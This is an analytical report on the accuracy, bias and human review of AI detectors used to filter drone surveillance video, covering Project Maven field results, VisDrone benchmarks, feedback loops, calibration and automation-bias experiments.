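For a sample of 1,000 clips, this chance is about 10 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, reviewers would have to open about 25,600 clips. If each clip lasts 40 seconds, analysts can watch all 1,089 flagged clips in about 12 hours, but checking the 25,600 would take 284 hours, or nearly 24 twelve-hour shifts.

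A sample with no misses is also weaker evidence than it seems. Finding none in 1,000 clips rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only miss rates above roughly 0.3 per cent. The whole discarded set could still contain almost 300 misses, which, with 90 confirmed hits, would mean a recall of 23 per cent.

Reviewers can save work by looking harder where misses are more likely. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a commercial system for sorting content by quality, in which people see the items that the software passes only through audits. To estimate the miss rate, its developers weight each audited item by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose an agency audits one in ten of the clips that scored just below the threshold, and one in 1,000 of the rest. If the audit turns up one miss in the first group, it counts as ten. With 90 confirmed hits, the estimated miss rate is

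10 ÷ (90 + 10) = 10%

If the one miss comes from the lower-scoring group, it counts as 1,000, and the estimate rises to 92 per cent. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights. This steadies the estimate, but it can undercount the misses that the software scored lowest.

### Where bias enters

Misses like these ten are often concentrated in certain places or among certain people, rather than scattered at random. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that experts use the word "bias" in two senses. The neutral sense covers any skew in a system, such as a self-driving car performing better in London because its training data came from there. The other sense is unfair treatment of a group. The filter's weakness with motorcycles is a bias in the neutral sense. It could become unfair if the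 filter were used to count civilians in a district where poorer families travel by motorcycle.

The terrain and buildings in the training images are one source of error. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software meant to identify protected civilian buildings that has learned what a church looks like from Western architecture. A high accuracy figure can conceal such gaps. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) illustrates this with two invented cases about radar that detects small drones. In one, the developer has trained and tested the software only on fixed-wing drones, and it fails when attackers use a rotary-wing model. In the other, all the training data came from clear, dry days, and the system malfunctions in a hailstorm. The buyers in both cases had relied on good test results. Janssens and Middeldorp propose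 that developers register their test designs in advance, so that buyers can see which conditions the tests left out.

Labelling can also introduce errors. A person who labels drone video may have to decide from a few pixels whether someone is carrying a rifle or a shovel, and expectations about the area can influence the answer. Bode and Bhila write that developers preparing a dataset remove data points they consider unimportant, which can introduce bias. Good examples of the rarest targets are also hard to obtain. According to an essay on the website about:intel, there are far more pictures labelled as cats than as terrorist couriers.

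Even a correct label can belong to a bad category. Armed forces treated men of a certain age in certain places as lawful targets before they used AI, and Blanchard and Bruun cite research on this use of the category "military-age male". A detector trained with this class learns to estimate sex and age from height, build and clothing, but not whether a man is fighting. If an integrator then gives the class a high importance weight, farmers and shopkeepers move up the queue along with fighters.

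*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes two ways such weaknesses can harm civilians. Software may mistake harmless people for threats, for example because it treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. It may also fail to detect civilians at all. If the training data contains few people in wheelchairs, software that checks for civilians near a target may miss someone who uses one. This second error is harder to notice, because an analyst can see and question a wrongly flagged migrant worker on a screen but has no reason to look again for someone missing from the civilian count.

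More representative training data would reduce both risks, but Bruun and Bo warn that collecting it may mean more surveillance of the local population. Existing archives reflect earlier decisions about where to send aircraft. If aircraft rarely flew over a district, the training data will contain little of its ordinary traffic, and a detector may perform worse there when regular flights begin. Bode and Bhila note that Maven's developers had particular groups of people in mind because they first built it for the campaign against Islamic State.

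### When hits decide where drones fly

The effect of a difference in recall between two places can grow if commanders use the filter's results to plan further flights. Suppose districts A and B have equal activity, and each flight hour over either records one relevant event. The filter's recall is 95 per cent in A, where the terrain resembles its training images, and 60 per cent in B. The unit has 100 flight hours in each period. It divides them equally in the first period, then in proportion to the previous period's confirmed hits.

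| Period | Hours over A | Hours over B | Hits in A | Hits in B | Total hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 30.0 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 61 | 39 | 58.2 | 23.2 | 81.5 |
| 3 | 71 | 29 | 67.9 | 17.1 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 75.9 | 12.1 | 88.0 |

The ratio of A's hours to B's grows by a factor of 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, each time. By the sixth period, A receives 91 of the 100 hours, although the two districts are equally active. Total hits rise throughout, so a commander who judged the programme by them would see steady improvement while the unit watched district B less and less.

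*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the general pattern a sampling feedback loop, in which a decision affects who appears in later data, and notes that one group may disappear from the pool. Bode and Bhila describe a military version. If a system repeatedly marks people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood as suspects and nobody corrects it, it may come to treat everyone there who matches the description as a threat. Here false alarms drive the loop, and the neighbourhood gets too much attention instead of too little.

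*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) mathematically analyses such loops in software that sends police to areas where it predicts crime and then learns from the crimes they discover. In its simplest model, an urn contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where an officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

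If officers discover a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends them only to the second. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so it does not reveal that the neighbourhoods are alike. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. By their estimate of the true rates of drug crime, the first area should have received about 57 per cent of visits. The model, which learned only from discovered crimes, ended up sending the officer there every time.

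Drone units don't plan flights by hit counts alone, because ground commanders also ask for coverage and other intelligence can direct an aircraft somewhere new. In the policing model, crimes that residents report are a similar outside source of information, and Ensign and colleagues found that they weaken the loop without removing it. Likewise, in the two-district example, if outside requests split half the flight hours equally between A and B, and only the other half follow hits, A's share settles at about 60 per cent instead of rising towards 100.

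Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the system by discounting discoveries from places that officers visit often. If officers make 90 per cent of their visits to one of two neighbourhoods, the system should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. Another version keeps every discovery but gives it less weight the more often officers visit the place. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the correction brought the predictions close to the true ratio of crime, although they still varied a good deal from run to run.

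For drones, the second version means dividing hits by flight hours. In every period, that gives 0.95 for district A and 0.60 for district B, so A's share stays at 61 per cent and the runaway stops. The share does not return to 50 per cent, because the filter still misses more in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries follow the true crime rate, and acknowledge that the solution may fail if they do not follow it. To restore the equal split, the unit would also have to divide by the recall in each district, which it can only estimate by reviewing discarded footage from both.

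### Do the categories create the threats?

The calculations so far assume that each clip either is or isn't relevant. Some critics think this assumption hides the most important error. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, the anthropologist Suchman (2025) argues that talk of "precision" confuses whether a weapon hits its target with whether the target was legitimate. Detectors raise a similar problem. Suppose 2,000 men of military age live in a district, 20 of them fighters, and a detector flags all 2,000 and nothing else. Its precision is 100 per cent for the class "military-age male" but 1 per cent as a way of finding fighters.

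Suchman gives the example of a Maven class reportedly called "ISIS pickup truck". A picture can show a pickup, and perhaps a flag or a mounted gun, but a labeller usually has to infer whose truck it is from the surroundings or from other intelligence. The model then learns whatever visual features the labelled trucks share. Engineers call the labels they train and test against "ground truth", but Suchman objects that the labels may have little to do with the lives of people on the ground.

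Downey (2023), in *Algorithmic predictions and pre-emptive violence*, goes further and claims that algorithms "summon forth" threats. In Downey's account, software trained on images from conflict zones, where people had already assumed that a threat was present, searches new footage for things that look similar. It reduces a mass of video to a single output that invites action and discards most of the rest. Downey compares this process to an aperture, an image borrowed from the political geographer Louise Amoore. The prediction can justify a strike against a threat that has not materialised and may never materialise.

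This argument is most convincing where a flag affects what happens next. Suppose analysts confirm trucks as belonging to Islamic State because they resemble earlier trucks with that label. Confirmed hits rise, more flights follow, and the growing count looks like a growing enemy presence, even if the trucks belong to farmers. But the argument is too strong as a claim about all such software. Downey writes that labelled images from conflict zones "can only ever" produce this bias, but developers can include harmless scenes in the training data, and a truck with a machine gun on it exists whether or not anyone has defined a class for it. Downey also cites an image classifier that mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had designed the turtle to fool the classifier, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes.

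According to an essay in about:intel, the US National Security Agency trained a program called Skynet on the few terrorist couriers it knew of and ran it on the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 5,500 of them. The people the program did flag included Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The essay argues that the mistake was to treat unusual behaviour as suspicious, and that the software was not inaccurate, since Zaidan's travel and communications may well have been as unusual as a courier's.

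Defenders of automation can reply that human analysts use categories too, as the history of "military-age male" shows. Robert Work, who founded Maven, said in 2021 that misidentified targets were the biggest contributor to accidental attacks. He said that AI would reduce such mistakes, but called this a hypothesis "to be proven". Suchman considers it a leap of faith, because the software depends on the same human knowledge it is supposed to improve on.

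Research on bail offers some support for Work's side. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors found that judges tended to treat noise as signal, and that an algorithm's predictions could improve on their decisions while reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. But that algorithm learned from what defendants did after release, whereas a detector trained on labellers' opinions of a picture has no independent record for correcting those opinions.

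The other part of the reply is that software is easier to test than a person. D'Amour explains that once a person has decided a case with help from AI, nobody can observe how that person would have decided it without the help. People may also rely on impressions that no one records. Software can process old cases again, and its developers usually know exactly which inputs it had. Downey's own evidence includes a successful test of this kind. The research group AlgorithmWatch gave a Google image service similar pictures of people holding a thermometer. The service labelled the object a gun when the person had dark skin and an electronic device when the person had light skin. Google corrected the fault after learning of it.

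The thermometer test worked because everyone agreed on what the object was. A label such as "ISIS pickup truck" is much harder to test if the only answers available come from the people who labelled the training data. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes the same problem with diagnoses, where data from ordinary practice cannot by itself show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. To find out, researchers usually need expert judgement, a separate measure of the outcome or a dedicated study. For drone video, they would need to find out from witnesses or later investigation who was in a sample of the trucks, then compare the answers with the labels.

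## Accuracy tests: benchmarks and field trials

Testers can measure a detector's recall on public benchmarks because people have labelled every object of the chosen classes in the images. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes VisDrone, the best-known benchmark for drone imagery. VisDrone has 10,209 still images and 263 video clips, taken with small commercial drones over 14 Chinese cities. Annotators drew more than 2.5 million boxes around objects in ten classes, including pedestrians, cars, buses and tricycles. There is no class for weapons or military vehicles, so a VisDrone score is only indirect evidence of how well a detector would work in military use.

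### How a benchmark scores a detector

A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps closely enough with the box a person drew. Researchers usually measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and require at least 0.5. To calculate average precision, they lower the detector's confidence threshold step by step and average the precision they get as recall rises. In the earlier ten-clip example, the four trucks ranked first, second, fourth and eighth. Precision at those points is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, so average precision is about 0.81.

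This number summarises performance across all thresholds, but a unit uses only one. The detector in the example scores 0.81 whether the unit sets the threshold at 0.8 and sees half the trucks, or at 0.3 and sees them all. To know how many trucks a unit will miss, a buyer needs the recall at the threshold that unit will use. The ActEV evaluations, run by the US standards agency NIST, come closer to this by measuring the share of activities missed at a set level of false alarms. They test software that detects activities in video, such as a person getting into a car, mostly with footage from fixed cameras.

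### Small objects and rare classes

According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), which presents a compact detector for drones, 68 per cent of VisDrone's objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. Almost a third of the objects in the validation set, which developers use to check a model, are smaller than 16 by 16. If each pixel covers 12 centimetres of ground, 16 pixels span less than two metres, so a person seen from above would fall in this smallest group.

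Detectors can do very badly on very small objects. In *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026), a lightweight model had an average precision of 0.010 out of 1 on objects under 16 by 16 pixels. Adding a branch that works on finer image detail raised this only to 0.021. Larger models should do better, but a drone that filters its own video may have room only for a small one. The choice of benchmark also matters. In the AU-AIR set of drone images, fewer than 1 per cent of objects are this small, and an average image contains about five objects, against 71 in VisDrone's validation set.

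Part of the problem is that benchmark scoring penalizes the same position error more heavily on small objects. If a detector places a 10-by-10-pixel box four pixels to one side, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43, and the benchmark counts the object as missed. The same error on a 100-by-100 box gives an overlap of 0.92. Either box would be good enough for an analyst who only needs the clip to appear in the queue.

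The rest of the problem is real, and *LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early stage of detection, when software shrinks the image and summarises it in blocks. In the detector the paper examines, each block covers 16 by 16 pixels. If the software first halves the image's width and height, a motorcycle 16 pixels across shrinks to eight and fills a quarter of one block. Later stages may not be able to restore the lost detail. Doubling the image's width and height would help, but it produces about four times as many blocks, and comparing them all with one another takes about 16 times as much computation.

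Zhang and colleagues instead magnify selected parts of the image. Their software divides it into 16 patches and measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. In settings that use less computation, it magnifies only the four, eight or twelve patches with the most fine detail. They report substantial gains on small and medium objects. In surveillance, though, selecting patches this way would add another ranking inside the detector. A person lying still on bare ground adds little fine detail, so the software might process that patch only at the lower resolution.

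The classes that models detect least accurately tend to be rare as well as small. *Attention from Above* (2026) attributes its model's lowest class scores to both factors, and *DroneScan-YOLO* lists bicycles, tricycles and pedestrians among the difficult targets. Cars dominate the training images. The classes with the lowest benchmark scores are therefore similar to what a military analyst may most need to find, such as a person on foot or a motorcycle.

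Even a high VisDrone score would not show how a detector performs in a new country. The organisers took the training and test images in different places but chose similar scenes for both, so the benchmark mainly tests detectors on new places that resemble the ones in the training images. Scores from different papers are also hard to rank. The organisers published labels for the validation images but not the test images, so developers who report validation scores may have tuned their models to those images. Zhang and colleagues built an additional test, DGDet-VisDrone, to measure how well detectors carry over to different kinds of imagery.

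### Maven's first trial

Most public information about Maven's accuracy comes from officials' remarks and journalists' interviews. The earliest figures are from December 2017, when Maven's team tried its software on live video from small ScanEagle drones at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After just over a week and six rounds of refinement, it was right about 80 per cent of the time.

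The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, and Allen reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand. The trial site still differed from the training video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, mentioned more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the footage. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for adjusting the software. A unit arriving somewhere new may therefore rely on its detector when it is least accurate.

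*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes less favorable results from Somalia, drawing on a book about Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Special operators there found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. They later found the software helpful at times, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

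The two accounts may describe different places, but both could also be true of the same software. Suppose 100 objects are in view and the detector labels 80 of them correctly and 20 incorrectly. It also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows. It has identified 80 per cent of the objects correctly, yet 120 of its 200 boxes, or 60 per cent, are wrong. Government Executive did not specify which of these measures the team used, how many objects it checked, or whether it tested the refined software on footage it had already used to refine it.

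### The missile test and calibration

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising targets. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while the program's confidence was 90 per cent, according to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 25 per cent figure comes from a test, although Military Times later described it as accuracy in "real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test did not measure the effect of each change separately.

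A change of viewing angle alone could make a detector much less accurate. A missile launcher seen from the side shows its height, its wheels and the outline of the missile, but from overhead it may be little more than a long rectangle, much like a lorry. A detector trained on side views has learned features that the overhead view doesn't contain. Simpson blamed the training data, and the armed forces cannot easily collect more of it, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly use artificial images to make up for the shortage.

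The program's misplaced confidence is a failure of calibration, the match between a detector's scores and how often it is right. Testers can check this by grouping detections by score, as in this invented example:

| Average score | Detections | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A common summary weights each gap by the number of detections in the group:

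(500 × 0.30 + 300 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.00) ÷ 1,000 = 0.18

On average, this detector's scores are 18 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Its developers could correct the scores by replacing 0.90 with 0.60 and 0.60 with 0.50. The detections would stay in the same order, so a queue built from this detector alone would not change. But a fixed threshold would hide different clips, and so would a queue that mixes several detectors.

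An overconfident detector can push other detectors' clips off an analyst's screen. In the earlier priority queue, the clip of armoured vehicles had a confidence of 0.90 and ranked second of four, with a score of 3.60. If detections like it were right only 25 per cent of the time, as in Simpson's test, its calibrated score would be 0.25 × 8 × 0.5, or 1.00, and it would rank last.

Calibration also depends on conditions. A correction based on oblique images would probably not have fixed the overhead ones. And calibration covers only the objects a detector has marked, so it does not account for missiles the detector missed.

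### Jungle, snow and sea spray

Maven's developers had the same problem on a larger scale when the programme moved beyond the desert. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were unfamiliar and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The software failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use it to assess battle damage. Scores began to recover after the team collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain their models. Manson gave no figure for the recovery but said it took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

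The most specific comparison with people comes from the same period. In *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article, York (2024) relayed Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent in snow. York gave no sample size and no figure for soldiers in snow, which presumably makes tanks harder for people to identify too. Manson said Maven's team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 per cent figure may come from later or separate testing, but without a description of the test, it is weak evidence of how far people outperform the software.

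A detector's overall accuracy can hide its failure in snow. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time in dry weather and 30 per cent in snow. If 95 per cent of the test images show dry weather and the rest show snow, its overall accuracy is 87 per cent. In a month when 60 per cent of the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 54 per cent, although the software hasn't changed. The test result would still have met the 85 per cent requirement in one of Janssens and Middeldorp's hypothetical purchasing cases. They argue that demanding a high rate gives developers a reason to adjust the test, and that buyers should care more about whether the rate is trustworthy than about how high it is.

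More data does not always fix poor accuracy. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reported that accuracy was still unsatisfactory, and that a drop of spray on the lens could disrupt tracking from a vessel with only one camera. A successful demonstration on clear images is weak evidence of how well an algorithm will perform in those conditions.

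Outsiders have few ways to check these figures. Maven's budget is classified, and Kraus writes that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. The percentages are public, but the images, thresholds and error counts behind them are not.

### An open example from disaster response

A civilian exercise on 19 May 2026 provides details that the military cases lack. In CURSE'26, organised by Florida State University, teams from Florida and Missouri practised flying small drones as they would after a disaster. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how CLARKE, a program that labels damage to buildings and roads, performed on image maps from nine flights. Agencies had already used CLARKE after two hurricanes in 2024.

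CLARKE achieved a micro F1 score of 0.834 on buildings, which equals the share of correct labels when each building receives exactly one. Manzini and colleagues call this part of the system mature, but only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled every building undamaged could have scored up to 0.90. They acknowledge the imbalance and say that the exercise could not test every level of damage. Their conclusion that CLARKE should work well in new places is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, especially as it had transferred poorly to the mountains of Pennsylvania in 2024.

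CLARKE performed badly on roads. It marked 35.3 per cent of the road length as damaged, whereas Manzini and colleagues expected about 5 per cent, mostly where vegetation or construction hid the road. Even if it had found every such stretch, no more than about 14 per cent of the length it marked would have been correct. On one flight it labelled nearly 80 per cent of the roads as totally damaged. The errors seem to have come mainly from road lines on a public map that did not line up with the drone images, so the program often assessed the ground beside the road. Shadows, trees and dark tar also contributed.

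In the exercise's workflow, a data manager examines the labels before emergency managers receive them. Manzini and colleagues insist that this check must be careful and that the checker needs skill in machine learning. A road planner who sees a red line on the finished map has no reason to suspect that a shadow caused it, but someone who knows the program may notice that the red lines follow the trees, or that a whole district looks implausibly bad. The data manager in CURSE'26 was one of the paper's authors, and most agencies would not have such an expert. Participants said they were satisfied with CLARKE's outputs, but user satisfaction is a poor substitute for this check.

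The exercise also exposed a gap in CLARKE's training data. Agencies usually send drones where they expect damage, so the training images included no complete map of an undamaged area. Past choices of where to fly can leave a similar gap in surveillance archives. Manzini and colleagues conclude that exercises test the workflow well but the model poorly, although they can reveal unusual cases that ordinary operations don't provide.

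### Recall in operations, and the machine with its analyst

None of the published Maven figures measures recall in real operations. Measuring it would require labels for the discarded footage too. A benchmark can measure recall on its own images, but the result may not hold for a different camera over different terrain.

The separate figures for soldiers and software also cannot show how accurate the two would be together. If the soldiers accepted every label, they would be right 60 per cent of the time, like the software. If their errors were unrelated to the software's, and they always chose correctly when their own judgement differed from the label, they would be right about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). The true figure depends on which mistakes the soldiers and software share and how carefully the soldiers check the labels.

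Manson reported that Maven's developers considered such comparisons unfair, because software can search far more territory than people can and then pass its finds to a person. Suppose an area contains 1,000 tanks, and analysts have time to look at images of only 100 of them. Treating the reported percentages as recall, and assuming that analysts can check everything the software flags, gives these results:

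| Method | Tanks analysts see | Tanks they identify | Tanks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 100 | 84 | 916 |
| Software, then analysts | 600 | 504 | 496 |
| Software in snow, then analysts | 300 | 252 | 748 |

By this calculation, even the detector hampered by snow triples the number of tanks found, which supports the developers' argument. But the calculation assumes that analysts identify 84 per cent of the tanks they see, whether or not the software has already labelled them. To test this, researchers would have to record every tank in a set of footage, then compare what analysts find in it with and without the software.

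## Experiments and interviews: how people check what a machine ranks

No published experiment appears to have made that comparison with working analysts and drone video. Researchers have run small experiments with drone operators and with professional analysts of radar images, but mainly to study trust, displays or expertise. Most of the evidence on how people check a machine comes from flight simulators, laboratory search tasks and online surveys, with a little from consulting analysts.

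People who review a machine's output can make errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong flag, for example by reporting a farmer's pickup as an armed vehicle because the software labelled it as one. They can also make errors of omission, in which they overlook something because the software did not flag it. Psychologists treat both as automation bias. Some people instead reject software that is more reliable than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A human reviewer is a sufficient safeguard only if such mistakes are rare, and in most of the experiments they were not.

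### A monitoring aid in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The participants were 80 students, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same number for the published version.

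Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Eight short flights included 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and the student had to press a particular button for each. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

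| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, even though a gauge could stay in the red for ten seconds in plain view. They also followed about two-thirds of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aid raised their total score because it helped with the 88 events where it worked. According to the published abstract, students without the aid did better, which matches the results for the events the aid missed but not the total in the NASA report. An agency that judged the aid by total score would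 adopt it, and would be right to if every event mattered equally.

The 3 per cent figure makes the unaided students look more watchful than they were. Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events, right or wrong, as noticing them, but an ordinary event required the correct response. The same rule applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is still fair. (The report also gives the aided students an accuracy of 65 per cent on these six events, which does not match an average of 2.44 misses.)

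On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still followed it when it was wrong, so telling analysts that a detector is fallible may do little. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Students working for course credit have less reason to be careful than an analyst whose report may lead to a strike, but professional pilots made such errors in simulators too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce the errors, and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable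 and to check.

A cockpit aid is also a different kind of system from a video filter, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The filter is harder to check than the cockpit aid. The students could have caught every event the aid failed to announce by looking at the gauges, but an analyst cannot see a truck in a clip that the filter has withheld.

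### Searching for rare targets

People often overlook things that seldom appear, even when no machine is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to study this, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The targets were just as visible, but searchers had less reason to expect them.

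*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when these appear in 10 per cent of trials or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Rarity cannot account for all of these misses, because early tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see. But experiments have found that rarity increases misses among trained radiologists and security officers too, so experience does not remove the effect.

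One explanation is that searchers who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists never look directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. Another explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They linked most misses of rare targets to moments when the searchers' minds had wandered. Analysts who spend more than 80 per cent of their time on surveillance in which very little happens have many chances for their minds to wander.

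Most of these experiments used still pictures, where a searcher can decide that nothing is there and move on, which isn't possible with live video. The effect also occurs in moving displays, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that stopping too early is not the cause there. Advice to keep looking longer may therefore help less with video than with stills.

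People are especially likely to miss a rare target when it is defined by a broad category. In *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were the rare ones, people missed 37.5 per cent of them, against 5 per cent of the specific targets. The category targets were harder to find even when both kinds were equally common, so rarity was only part of the reason. An analyst ordered to follow a white pickup and report anything else of military interest has a similar pair of tasks, and would probably do worse at the second.

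A filter can make relevant clips less rare among those it shows. In the earlier example, filtering raised the share of relevant clips from one in 1,000 to about one in 12. But one in 12 is still in the range where people in laboratory search experiments often miss targets, so an analyst may overlook a truck that the software has correctly put in the queue.

Reviewers can overlook misses in the same way, so an audit of the discarded set is less dependable than calculated earlier. Opening 25,600 clips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss only if reviewers recognise every miss they open. If they overlook 40 per cent, the chance falls to about 82 per cent. To bring it back to 95 per cent, they would have to open about 42,700 clips and watch for 474 hours instead of 284. They may overlook more than 40 per cent, because targets in the laboratory were far more common than misses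 in the discarded set.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice on a military identification task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Respondents compared the features of an aircraft in a picture with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then had either ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft.

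In most rounds, respondents gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could accept or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. In the remaining rounds, respondents received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

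Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make analysts more willing to accept its advice.

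The rise from 20 to 25 per cent is fairly small, though, and few respondents were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake, since someone who corrects a wrong answer after good advice has used the tool well. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, at a rate of nearly 70 per cent compared with about 50 per cent for those with the least.

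The largest weakness is that most respondents could hardly do the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Respondents who were close to guessing had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that there is no reason to expect the public to differ from people who do such identification for their work, but a later experiment with military cadets suggests that the two groups do differ.

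#### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues then counted two kinds of error in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the picture.

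| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

According to the paper, these percentages cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals used to calculate them are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Since the advice was wrong in roughly half of those rounds, members of the public followed wrong advice in about 18 per cent of the rounds where they received it, and cadets in about 8 per cent. These rates agree with the paper's adjusted estimates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. They also include people whose first answer was already wrong, so the share must be higher among people who had a right answer to give up.

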